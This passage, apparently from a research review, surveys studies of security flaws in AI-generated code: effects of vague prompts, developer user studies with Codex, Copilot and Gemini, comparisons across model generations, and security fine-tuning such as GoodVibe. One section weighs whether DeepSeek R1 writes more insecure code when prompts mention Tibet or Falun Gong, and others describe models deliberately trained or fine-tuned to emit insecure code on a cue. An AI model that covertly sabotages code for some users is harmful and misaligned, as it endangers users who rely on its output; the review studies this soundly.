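Existing code is harder to dismiss as irrelevant, because developers often want new code to match it. In 2021, Copilot nearly always continued an insecure database function with more insecure code. In *SoK: Understanding (New) Security Issues Across AI4Code Use Cases* (2025), newer models given a single vulnerable example did not reproduce its flaw, even when instructed to imitate its pattern. A single example influences a model much less than a whole project written the same way, so the two results may be compatible.

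### Unclear and contradictory requests

The effects are larger when the request leaves out part of the task. In *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote four versions of each of 165 Python tasks. The versions ranged in clarity from one that read like an engineer's specification to one that gave only a general aim and sometimes contradicted itself. All four were similar in length, and none mentioned security or suggested an unsafe method. Ten models wrote the code, and the researchers calculated vulnerability rates only for programs that met the functional requirements.

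The average vulnerability rate across eight categories of weakness rose from 19% with the clearest requests to 34% with the least clear. The table shows five of the categories and the effect of having the model review and revise its code.

| Weakness | Clearest request | Least clear request | Least clear, with self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 49.8% | 42.4% |
| Handling of unusual conditions | 23.1% | 58.6% | 49.4% |
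| Protection mechanisms, including cryptography | 31.9% | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| Injection | 31.3% | 30.8% | 19.8% |
| Calculation errors | 4.8% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each task requires. Cryptography mostly requires recalling the right library, while access control requires reasoning through the logic, which is harder when the request is vague. They argue that models facing uncertainty take the simplest route, which is often insecure.

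Missing information may be a better explanation. The lower-quality prompts left out details such as input checks and error handling, which are functional requirements but also prevent many access-control and error-handling flaws. The self-review results fit this explanation, since review cut injection flaws by about a third but left access-control flaws three times as common as with the clearest request. A model can protect a database query against injection without being told to, but the rules for who may delete an invoice have to be supplied.

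Functional correctness also fell markedly as the requests became less clear. Excluding broken programs keeps them from counting as security failures, but the rates for clear and unclear requests may then come from different tasks. Comparing only tasks that a model completed under both conditions would help. When requirements contradict each other, whether a program works is partly a matter of opinion, and language models judged both this and security.

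Wang and colleagues separated the effect of missing content from that of word choice. They rewrote every prompt twice without changing its meaning, once with different words and sentence structures and once with the information in a different order. With the clearest requests, the access-control rate was 13.6% for the original and 12.4% and 13.7% for the rewrites. With the least clear requests, it was 49.8% for the original and 49.8% and 53.0% for the rewrites. Other categories were similarly stable, so wording alone had little effect on average. Individual flaws can still appear or disappear when a prompt is reworded. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that a score for how often GPT-5.2's flaws recurred ranged from 24% to 50% across five versions of the prompts with the same meaning.

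### Removing one phrase at a time

*The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a request matter most. Starting from 150 requests, the researchers used a grammatical parser to create variants with one phrase removed, 4,320 for each of three programming languages. Three open models wrote the code, and the static analyser CodeQL checked it.

The overall effect was small. Across the three models combined, 38.7% of the Python programs from the original requests were vulnerable, compared with 43.2% from the variants. This increase appears in the paper's table, although its text describes the Python variants as less vulnerable than the originals. In Java, the rate rose clearly for only one of the three models, and in C it stayed below 2% throughout.

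Some phrases seemed to matter much more than others. In Python, prompts missing phrases built on words such as "how" or "when" had vulnerability rates 1.73 to 1.88 times those of the other variants. The ratio was about 1.25 to 2.24 when the missing text came from the second sentence or later, and the vulnerability rate reached 100% for cuts to some late sentences. In Java, cuts to the first sentence mattered most, with ratios of 1.61 to 2.31. Cicalese and colleagues conclude that the opening of a prompt defines the task and the end often contains the conditions that keep the code safe.

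That conclusion is doubtful because they compared each group of variants with all the others, not with the original requests. Only long requests have a sixth sentence, so if long requests describe riskier programs, edits to that sentence will appear dangerous even if they change nothing. Some groups also seem tiny. The rates for "how" and "when" phrases in Python were 85.2%, 77.8% and 70.4%, which match 23, 21 and 19 programs out of 27.

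Deleting a phrase can also change what the user asked for. A request to show records "only if" the user is authorised contains a security requirement, and deleting that condition removes the requirement. The study included no functional tests, so it cannot show whether the edited requests made the code less secure specifically or worse in general.

### A tendency that depends on context is not an intention

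If a model writes a secure, working program for a task under the plain prompt but regularly writes a working, insecure one when the prompt mentions Tibet, it was able to write the secure version. The difference is evidence of a propensity that depends on context, but we can't tell from the rates why the model has it.

Intent, as an explanation for the vulnerable code, could mean that DeepSeek trained the model to sabotage certain users, or that the model itself pursues that goal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US research institute, suggested intent in the title of its 2025 policy brief, *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias*. As evidence of built-in bias, the brief states that the vulnerabilities appeared only after the model had finished reasoning. CrowdStrike's report describes that pattern for refusals, not for vulnerabilities.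 R1 would sometimes plan a full answer to a request to write code for Falun Gong and then decline to give it.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its models to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Training R1 to follow the Chinese government's line may have led it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, which then affected its code. Tom's Hardware mentions a more ordinary possibility, that the training data contains less good code connected with Tibet than with the United States. Deliberate training is also possible, since researchers have experimentally trained models to write insecure code on a cue, as with the learned prefixes examined in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026).

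Any of these causes could produce the 19% and 27.2%, but they would lead to different results in other tests. If the cause is a shortage of good code, R1 should also do worse for small, remote places that are not politically sensitive. If it is a negative association, harsh descriptions of an invented group might have the same effect as the name of a real one. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as training records showing that DeepSeek rewarded insecure code for particular groups, or reasoning in which the model repeatedly plans a flaw and then writes it.

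## User studies of developers working with assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the requests and scored whatever the model returned. In ordinary use, a developer decides what to ask for, reads some of the answer, and keeps, changes or discards it. The result of a user study therefore depends on the developer's choices as well as on what the model writes.

Suppose an assistant returns insecure code for a share *d* of the requests that people actually make. Its users repair a share *r* of that code, and they add a flaw to a share *b* of the code that was secure. The insecure share of the finished programs is then

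*d*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *d*)*b*.

With *d* = 40%, *r* = 10% and *b* = 5%, the result is 39%. An assistant that returns insecure code 80% of the time gives the same 39% if its users repair 52.5% of it. A study that counts only the finished programs can't distinguish these two cases. *d* also depends on more than the model, because a developer may lower it by adding a security reminder.

### Five security tasks with Codex

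In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people, about 85% of them students, to work with access to an OpenAI Codex model (33 people) or without it (14). The researchers told everyone that the problems were related to security, gave them two hours, and let both groups search the web. They dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

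The table gives the results for the other five. An answer could count as secure without working, so the last two columns show the share that were both secure and fully correct.

| Task | Secure, with Codex | Secure, without | Secure and working, with Codex | Secure and working, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
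| Open files in one folder only | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

In the file task, one participant asked Codex for a function that opens a file, then added that it must not open files outside `/safedir`. Even so, Codex returned insecure code, which the participant accepted. The code checked whether the path started with `/safedir`, but `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes that check and leads outside the folder, because `..` means "go up one level". A secure version works out where the path leads before checking it.

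The group with Codex did worse on the first four tasks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The control group had only 14 people, so one person's answer changes its result on a task by 7 percentage points. On the database task, 12 of 33 assisted answers allowed SQL injection, compared with 1 of 14 without help (exact test, *p* ≈ 0.07). Perry and colleagues ran regressions that adjusted for experience, student status and security classes. After correction for multiple tests, access to Codex had no significant effect on any single task, and the effect across all tasks fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.056).

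On every task, participants with Codex also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group did. Codex users who trusted the tool less tended to give more secure answers. On the file task, those with secure answers rated their trust at 1.5 out of 5, and those with insecure answers at 4.0. The gap was wider on the signing task, but only one Codex user gave a secure answer there.

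### What the prompt logs show

Perry and colleagues recorded every request and response. Only 1.0% of prompts mentioned security, even though everyone knew that the tasks concerned it. These prompts came from about two people, one of whom wrote "make this more secure" above a C function.

When each answer was compared with the nearest Codex output, 87% of secure answers had needed significant edits. Participants with security experience copied a smaller share of outputs directly than the others did, at 9% compared with 22% on the encryption task and 7% compared with 25% on the database task.

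Secure answers were also more common among participants who wrote their own function declarations or helper functions, and less common among those who used Codex's last output as their next prompt. Participants who raised the temperature gave fewer insecure answers on most tasks. These correlations do not show that raising the temperature or writing helper functions makes code safer, since skilled programmers may be more likely to do both.

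The researchers then watched screen recordings to trace each mistake. Among participants with Codex, 73% mishandled symbolic links (files that point to other files) with the assistant involved, and 15% did so without it. For SQL injection, the figures were 30% and 6%. These numbers probably overstate the model's role, because the researchers counted a mistake under "AI" whenever the assistant was involved, even if the user and a web page also contributed.

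Access to Codex may also have made participants' code less secure by replacing web searches that would have helped them more. Some participants learned from the web how to resolve a file path safely, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched less. If so, part of the difference between the groups reflects the quality of the web pages that the group with the assistant missed.

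### A linked list in C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reported a more reassuring result. Students had two weeks to write 11 functions in C for a shopping list stored as a linked list, in which each item holds the memory address of the next. Half received Copilot-style suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Of 105 volunteers, 58 handed in code, 29 from each group.

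Sandoval and colleagues chose a 10% margin in advance, following a convention from medical trials, and tested the hypothesis that the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was over 10% higher than the control group's. They could reject it for functions that compiled (*p* = 0.04) but narrowly could not for functions that also passed the basic tests (*p* = 0.06), although the assisted group averaged 22% fewer severe flaws per line in the functions that passed. Later papers, including *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024), often report the 10% margin as a measured increase in security bugs.

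The researchers also had Codex complete the whole assignment by itself, prompting it again up to ten times whenever a function did not compile. They audited five of these solutions by hand. This arm comes close to measuring the model's default behaviour on the task.

| Who wrote the code | Functions that compiled | Severe flaws | Severe flaws per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 139 | 290 | 2.09 |
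| Students with Codex | 204 | 451 | 2.21 |
| Codex alone, five solutions | 49 | 99 | 2.02 |

Severe flaws were slightly more frequent per function in the assisted students' code, but less frequent per line. The two measures average the data differently, and a difference that changes sign between them is probably small. The assisted group also finished more functions, so its total number of severe flaws was 56% higher. Whether that counts as harm depends on whether someone would have written the functions that the unassisted group didn't finish anyway.

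### Why the two studies differ

The programming language explains part of the contrast. Perry and colleagues also found no large difference on their one C task, where Codex often answered in JavaScript or Go and no participant copied its output directly. The task matters too. To sign a message securely, participants needed a suitable library and a safe source of randomness, and Codex tended to suggest unsafe ones. Many of the flaws in the shopping-list task were missing checks for null pointers, which students and Codex both left out, so Codex's omissions couldn't lower security much.

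The participants are less likely to explain the different results, since both studies relied mainly on students. But Perry and colleagues gave them two hours for several separate tasks, while Sandoval and colleagues gave them two weeks for a single program. The measures also differed. The first study counted people whose answer was secure, and the second counted flaws per line, a rate that can stay the same even when the number of completely secure answers changes.

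Neither study was large enough to detect a modest effect. A study that compares two groups on one task needs roughly 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in secure answers from 50% to 40%. The results are therefore compatible. Codex could have lowered security on tasks that required unfamiliar libraries and made little difference to pointer handling in C.

In a later, larger study, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 159 developers who built a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. The researchers told all of them to pay attention to security and scored their work out of five, with one point requiring a salted, purpose-built password hash such as bcrypt. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but more experienced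 programmers scored higher.

Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a smaller one. They also excluded 30 of the 189 people who finished because they had not kept to their assigned tools, which may have made the groups less comparable. Unlike Sandoval and colleagues, they did not test whether any difference fell within a stated margin.

### Professionals using security interfaces

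*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 44 professional developers using GitHub Copilot with GPT-4o. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program read a user's Gmail through OAuth, which grants access without sharing the password. The researchers varied both the order of the tasks and which one was done with Copilot.

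Because everyone worked under both conditions (a within-subject design), neither condition contained only the better programmers. But nobody did the same task twice, so for each task the researchers still compared 22 people with 22 others.

Copilot helped developers produce working code. On the OAuth task, 20 of 22 developers succeeded with Copilot, taking 23 minutes on average, while 10 of 22 succeeded without it, taking 62 minutes. Everyone completed the connection task, in 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without.

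No program in either condition was fully secure. On the connection task, 18 of 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the encryption protocol or failed to specify a version. All 44 omitted hostname verification, the check that a certificate belongs to the intended server. Without it, an attacker who holds a valid certificate for another site could intercept the connection. Because all 44 omitted it, this result can't show whether Copilot makes the omission more or less likely.

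Java's default settings reject certificates from unknown issuers, which protected 41 of the 44 developers even if neither they nor Copilot addressed the risk. The other three replaced those settings with code that accepted any certificate.

### When developers did ask about security

The researchers told participants that their code would be judged on security, but only seven mentioned security to Copilot. Five of them did so by copying a sentence from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately, and their cases show different ways a flaw can survive.

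One developer told Copilot to act as a security expert. The code in its first answer still accepted every certificate, though Copilot advised replacing that part before real use. When the developer asked for a second check, Copilot fixed the problem. The other developer finished the OAuth task and asked for a security review. Copilot recommended encrypted storage for credentials, among other things, and the developer stopped without changing the code.

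Mousavi and colleagues then reopened the 38 conversations still available and added a request to review the code and improve it according to security best practices. On the connection task, Copilot corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 cases. It added hostname verification in 42% of cases and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest. Copilot could therefore write many of the missing defences, which the developers had not requested.

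The same request helped much less on the OAuth task. Copilot warned about storing secrets and access tokens unprotected, but the fixes it suggested were inadequate. It never mentioned PKCE, which lets the login service confirm that the program redeeming a login code is the one that requested it. Naming PKCE in the request would have shown whether the model could implement it.

Developers rarely recognised the problem. Of the 22 who used Copilot on each task, one on the connection task and two on the OAuth task disagreed with the statement that their solution was secure. Without Copilot, three and five disagreed, and the difference was not significant.

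### Accepting insecure code

*Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) held the assistant's behaviour nearly constant by fine-tuning a code model to give insecure answers to two Python tasks. Sixty-one students used the model through Bifröst, a classroom system that logs what students do and reports flaws to them afterwards. Nearly all had taken a security course. The instructions did not mention security or reveal the tampering.

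For an encryption task, the model suggested ECB mode, which reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext. The students submitted it in 58 of 61 cases. For a task that runs Linux commands, the model suggested the option `shell=True`, which can let an attacker add commands, and all but one student kept it.

Before the tasks, 31 students had said that they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted code that used ECB. The other three were the only students who avoided it. Two of them had named a secure mode in their prompt, and the model supplied it. The third received ECB and replaced it, and was also the one who removed `shell=True`.

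In the formula, *d* was close to 100% and *r* was close to zero. But Park and colleagues had no group without an assistant, so the study doesn't show how many students would have chosen ECB on their own. The second task is also less clear-cut, because a static analyser flags `shell=True` wherever it appears, but the option is dangerous only if an attacker can influence the command.

After seeing reports on their own code, 21 students answered a second survey, and the share expressing distrust of the assistant rose from 48% to 71%. Most of those who already distrusted it had still accepted its flaws, so the rise is weak evidence that the students would accept fewer flaws next time. Park and colleagues did not test whether they would.

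### What people ask for outside the laboratory

Developers often describe more careful habits than they show when observed. Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals, who said they generally mistrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would a colleague's code. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals about security and then watched them program with Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal. None of the 15 included a security requirement in the first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview.

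Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. Once a feature worked, some participants routinely asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. This could be sensible if the review reliably happened, but it competes with deadlines for developers' time. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the assistant caused the change.

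A much larger dataset comes from people who did not know that anyone would judge their code. In *WildCode Revisited*, an extended version of a 2025 conference paper, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues analysed 82,843 conversations in which ChatGPT wrote code between April 2023 and May 2024. A static analyser flagged code in 1,214 of the English conversations. An automatic classifier found only 6 requests about secure coding in all the follow-up messages in those conversations. It may have missed some, but such requests would be rare even if it had missed many.

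The flaws are harder to count. The analyser's rules flagged about a fifth of the conversations that involved hash functions, but some of the flagged code may be harmless. In Python, the rule against MD5 matched 33 snippets, while the rule for MD5 used on passwords matched only 2. MD5 can be harmless for other purposes, such as finding duplicate files. The conversations also don't show what users did with the code afterwards.

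Khanmohammadi and colleagues also gave 1,126 of the original requests to five newer models. They tried each request four ways: unchanged, with an instruction to act as a security researcher, with a warning that the code had a security issue, and with the analyser's list of flaws in the old ChatGPT answer. For most models, including the list led to the lowest "risk score".

That score is the average severity of the flaws found, with 5 points for a severe flaw, 3 for a medium one and 1 for a minor one. It doesn't measure how often flaws occur. Suppose a model writes 100 severe and 100 minor flaws by default, for a score of 3. If a reminder cuts these to 50 and 10, the score rises to 4.3, even though the code has 70% fewer flaws. The score also did not differ significantly between the original requests and those with the list. The test uses realistic requests, but it provides little evidence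 about whether the reminders made code safer.

### Dividing responsibility between user and model

Sandoval and colleagues traced 564 flaws in the assisted students' code, 63% to the students and 36% to Codex suggestions they had accepted. Since the students had written 60% of the lines, a line of their code was about as likely to contain a flaw as a line of Codex's. These shares do not measure responsibility for the flaws.

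To store an item's name safely, the program has to copy the text. Many students stored only its address, so the list could point to memory that the program had since released for other uses. In 17 of the 24 affected submissions, this mistake first appeared in a Codex suggestion. In the other seven, the student wrote it first, and Codex then suggested it to five of them. Because code from each side became context for the other, the person or model that typed a line need not be the source of its error.

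Several parties may each have been able to prevent the same flaw. When a developer accepts code that uses an outdated encryption protocol, the developer could have asked for a secure one, the model could have used a secure one by default, and the library could have refused the outdated one. The shares of flaws that each party could have prevented may therefore add up to more than 100%.

Responsibility for insecure code is easier to assign by asking what each party knew. The participants in Mousavi and colleagues' study knew that security counted but mostly did not tell Copilot. That omission was theirs, but Copilot's default was also poor, because no plausible reading of "open an SSL connection" favours a broken protocol. The developer who asked for a review and then ignored the advice bears more of the responsibility for the flaws that remained. In Perry and colleagues' file task, the participant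 stated the restriction and received a check that did not enforce it. The participant could have tested the check, but the model did not follow the request.

Who is responsible for the problem is also a separate question from who can most easily fix it. Suppose a reminder makes an additional 20% of programs secure, similar to the gains for some recent models. If it appears in only 1% of requests, it improves 0.2% of all programs. The company that runs the assistant could achieve nearly the whole 20% gain by adding the same instruction to every request, without developers having to change their habits.

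### A design that separates the parts

A randomised comparison of people with and without an assistant can show how access affects the finished code, but not whether insecure code comes from the model's defaults, poor requests or careless acceptance of suggestions. It also provides almost no evidence about the model's capability. To separate these factors, researchers have to vary the assistant's behaviour as well as its availability.

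Two studies are partial precedents. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who manipulated ChatGPT's answers and found that security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Oh and colleagues in which professionals with a deliberately corrupted assistant were more likely to write insecure code.

A fuller experiment could give developers several tasks, including the password function, and randomly assign each task to one of four conditions: no assistant, an unmodified assistant, one with a hidden instruction to use secure defaults, or one that leaves out a particular defence unless the developer asks for it. The last assistant has to obey explicit security requests, as the Bifröst model did when students named a secure mode, because otherwise the experiment would measure sabotage. The researchers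 would separately randomise whether the task description mentions security.

The researchers would log every prompt, answer and edit, and run the functional and security tests on both the code the assistant delivered and the code the developer submitted. The change between the two sets of results gives *r* and *b*. The prompts show how often developers pass on a security requirement they were given. The researchers would then replay the logged prompts many times on the unmodified assistant, without a developer, to estimate *d* for realistic requests. Replaying them with a generic reminder and then an exact hint would show how many of the insecure answers the model could have avoided.

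Suppose 90% of programs are insecure at submission when the assistant delivered insecure code, 5% when it delivered secure code, and 40% when developers worked alone. If *d* is the share of cases in which the assistant delivers insecure code, then using it doesn't increase the share of insecure programs as long as 0.9*d* + 0.05(1 − *d*) is at most 0.4, or *d* is at most about 41%. A company could use that threshold to judge a new model by replaying the same prompts, without recruiting developers again. The threshold would differ between tasks, and it would hold only while developers kept prompting the assistant and checking its code as before.

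For the insecure condition, researchers should tell participants about the deception afterwards and keep all of the code out of real products. A developer who spots one planted flaw may become suspicious of every later answer, so the researchers should randomise the order of tasks and analyse each person's first task separately.

Agents make the experiment more important and more difficult, because a developer may accept a whole application without opening most of its files. Bappy and colleagues observed people using an agent but did not vary its behaviour. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* varied the prompts given to two agents across 400 web applications, but no developers took part. A study that combined the two approaches would also need to log which files the developer opened, since developers can't repair flaws they never saw.

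## What newer models and security training show

Another way to find out why assistants write insecure code is to compare a model with its successor, or with a version of itself given security training. Suppose an old model writes 60 working programs in 100 attempts, 30 of them insecure, and its successor writes 90, 45 of them insecure. The successor is a much better programmer, but half of its working code is still insecure, so general coding ability was not the obstacle. The models may lack security knowledge or have a habit of leaving defences out, and security training may help to distinguish the two. A model that improves a lot after very little training may have known the defences already, although it may also have learned them from the training examples.

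### Three generations of models on the same tasks

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven families: Google, OpenAI, and five makers of open-weight models (Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax). They included three successive flagships from each family, and smaller, cheaper models from some. Every model attempted each of the 119 CWEval tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs.

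In every family, the newest flagship wrote code that was both secure and working more often than the first did, but none wrote only secure code. Santos de Moura and colleagues also track the share of all attempts that work but are insecure. For OpenAI's models, this share fell from 30% for GPT-4o to about 10% for GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google's models, it barely changed, and the researchers conclude that the security of their code improved only about as fast as their ability to write working code.

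But the gap can hide progress, because a model that writes more working code has more chances to write insecure working code. The table shows this for Google's models, though the older model's figures are approximate.

| Model | Working | Secure and working | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 69% | 38% | 31% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 94% | 66% | 28% | 30% |

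If the insecure share of Google's working code had stayed at 45%, the gap would have grown to 42 points. The actual gap was smaller, so Google's working code became noticeably more secure. The other six families narrowed the gap on single attempts while their working rates mostly rose, so their insecure shares fell too.

The gap narrowed in later models, so these results don't rule out general coding ability as the obstacle. Better programming may explain some of the improvement in security, and so may deliberate security training, which the developers don't describe in enough detail to check. Reasoning before answering may also have helped, since the first Google and OpenAI models did not do it and the later ones did. It can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's gap fell by 9 points across three flagships that all ran without reasoning. CWEval has also been public since January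 2025, so later models may have seen its tasks in training.

Comparing models with similar coding skill is more informative. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote working code nearly as often as the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its gap was 6 points wider. An inability to write working code for these tasks therefore doesn't explain the smaller model's wider gap.

Santos de Moura and colleagues also calculated the gap for 50 attempts, which is the expected share of tasks on which a model writes at least one working program but no secure one. This is closer to a measure of capability. The gap was about 11 points smaller for Google's newest flagship than for its first. It was 7 points larger for Qwen's middle model, which Alibaba specialised for code, than for that model's predecessor, although the gap on single attempts hardly changed. Santos de Moura and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model lost security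 entirely on some tasks. Alternatively, its answers may have become more uniform. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will stop producing the occasional secure version, even if it knows as much as before.

### Weaknesses that stayed and weaknesses that returned

Two weaknesses remained after almost every upgrade. One is log injection, in which an attacker puts a line break into a message so that the rest looks like a separate log entry. The models typically wrote `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` without removing line breaks from `msg`. The other is HTTP response splitting, in which line breaks let an attacker add headers to a web server's reply.

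Santos de Moura and colleagues say that these failures are not a limit of capability, because the fix is a single step and GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against response splitting. This is good evidence about GPT-5 on response splitting, but weak evidence about the other models and about log injection, which every model family failed to prevent nearly every time. The other models may simply have failed to identify line breaks as dangerous. Giving them an exact hint on these few tasks would show which of them could write the fix.

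Other weaknesses came back after earlier models had largely avoided them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that passes untrusted text to `eval()`, the mistake in the web calculator, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started doing it again. GPT-4o's working programs never read past the end of a memory buffer, but those written by OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, wrote less secure code than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest average rates.

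For a text-search task, earlier flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that looked for the exact text the caller supplied. The newest ones wrote code that treated it as a regular expression, a pattern that can match many different strings. Some patterns take an extremely long time to check against certain strings, so an attacker who supplies both can tie up the server. This regression came from the use of a more powerful feature, and probably not from a loss of knowledge about the danger. However, CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so a single changed choice can look like a large regression.

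Differences between programming languages also show that a model can pass a security test without knowing that the danger exists. When the task was to check a signed login token, 73% of working Go programs were insecure because they accepted signing algorithms they should have rejected. In Python the figure was 4%, because the standard choice of library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it will read a token. Python did worse when programs loaded YAML data. 80% of working Python programs were insecure and none of the JavaScript ones were, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

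### Why other studies report little progress

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues (2026) tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same 119 tasks. They found that the gap narrowed by a small but significant amount for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, and concluded that security is not a by-product of scaling up models.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cannavale and colleagues mainly report whether a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. By that measure, all three families already wrote working code for over 90% of tasks, so functional skill grew too little to compare with security. On single attempts, the gap for their GPT models fell from 36% to 14%, close to the fall from 30% to 13% in the later study. They turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning, so the fall in their study does not depend on it.

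The studies disagree mainly about open-weight models, and the choice of models explains most of that disagreement. Llama was the only open-weight family in the earlier study, and the last version tested, Llama 4 Scout, was a smaller model that Cannavale and colleagues chose partly because of limited hardware. All five open-weight families in the later study improved.

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, shows the least progress. The average model passed the security check on 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in both the company's first report and its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). Veracode sells tools that detect security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in finding that AI-generated code needs scanning. Its data are still useful, but the flat average depends heavily on the tasks.

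Veracode's 80 tasks are divided equally among four weaknesses. Across all the models tested, the average pass rate was 87% for weak cryptography, 83% for SQL injection, 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. A model that always avoided the first two weaknesses and never avoided the other two would score 50%, and six of the eleven newest models scored between 50% and 53%. The average can't rise much unless models improve at cross-site scripting and log injection. CWEval's results also show a lack of progress on log injection, but that is only one of the 31 weaknesses it covers. The two benchmarks' results differ on cross-site scripting, since OpenAI's newest flagship wrote no programs that worked but were vulnerable on CWEval's tasks for that weakness.

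To avoid these two weaknesses, a model has to know whether a value came from a user and so needs cleaning, but a model that writes a single function can't see the rest of the program. Veracode argues that this is a limitation of the models' architecture, but the prompt imposes it, since an agent could open the other files. Veracode also avoided variable names that would make the answer obvious. Some failures may therefore be reasonable guesses about missing information, though a cautious programmer who didn't know where a value came from would usually clean it anyway.

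Veracode also scores code differently, checking whether it compiles and then scanning it with its own static analyser. It never tests whether the program works, so its data can't show whether the insecure share of working code has changed. Model size made almost no difference, at least on these tasks. Models with over 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and those with fewer than 20 billion averaged 51%.

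### GoodVibe: training a small part of the model

*GoodVibe* (Thang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) proposed that models already know how to write secure code and mainly lack "security awareness". If so, adjusting the few parts of a model that deal with security should be enough.

To find those parts, they showed each model programs labelled secure or insecure and asked it to classify them. They then measured how strongly the classification error depended on each neuron, which here means one output of a layer in the network. The score of neuron *i* is

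*s*ᵢ = average of |∂*L*/∂θᵢ|,

where *L* is the error on one program and θᵢ stands for the neuron's parameters. A high score means that a small change to the neuron would change the model's verdicts a lot. Thang and colleagues selected the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, froze everything else, and trained the model to write the secure answers. Neurons with similar scores shared their updates, which left an average of 1.9 million adjustable numbers in models with about 9 billion parameters.

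The training and test tasks came from CyberNative, the dataset of short questions that Xu and colleagues used for BRACE. Averaged over six open models, the share of programs that a small language model judged safe rose from 35.1% to 87.5% in C++ and from 59.3% to 76.0% in Java. When GPT-5.2 judged the programs instead, the share rose much less, from 46.1% to 75.5% in C++ and from 66.7% to 71.5% in Java.

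Thang and colleagues report an average loss of only 1% on general tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and coding, but they did not test whether the programs judged safe also worked. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) criticise this omission, which they find in most studies of secure code generation. An older training method, SafeCoder, shows why it matters. SafeCoder scored 80% in C++ and 83% in Java, about as well as GoodVibe with the small judge. But when Peng and colleagues ran a SafeCoder model on CWEval, it produced much less code that was both secure and working than the same model without the training.

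### Does a small adjustment reveal existing ability?

A large improvement after light training doesn't have to come from knowledge the model already had, because the 1.9 million numbers being trained may well be enough to hold the new knowledge needed. Stored at 16 bits each, they take up 3.8 megabytes. Training can't use all of that space efficiently, but a rule such as "check the length before copying" needs only a few dozen bytes, and a dataset of short tasks with recurring flaws may not require many such rules.

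A control experiment by Thang and colleagues also weakens the idea that they had located the model's security knowledge. When they trained randomly chosen neurons instead, the safe share was 24% lower in C++ and 15% lower in Java than with the neurons they had selected, but more than half of the original gain in C++ remained. The choice of neurons mattered, but much of the improvement came from training on secure answers, regardless of which neurons were trained.

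Their test of prompts is better evidence of unused ability. Adding "write code in a secure manner" to the request, without any training, raised the safe share in Java from 59.3% to 75.0%, almost the same as training achieved. For Java, then, training may have done little more than make the models behave as if someone had asked for security. In C++, the same instruction raised the share only to 51.6%, far below the 87.5% after training. The remaining gain could reflect new knowledge, or knowledge that a short instruction does not bring out. Comparing results on individual tasks would help show which, because if training mostly fixed the programs that the instruction also fixed, the models could already write them securely.

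*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (May 2026) illustrates the opposite problem. Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues gave five models ten unfinished programs in each of four languages. Fine-tuning cut the share of samples with a detected weakness by 63–68%, depending on the model. The best prompting method, in which the model first wrote its own instructions for secure coding, cut it by 40–54%.

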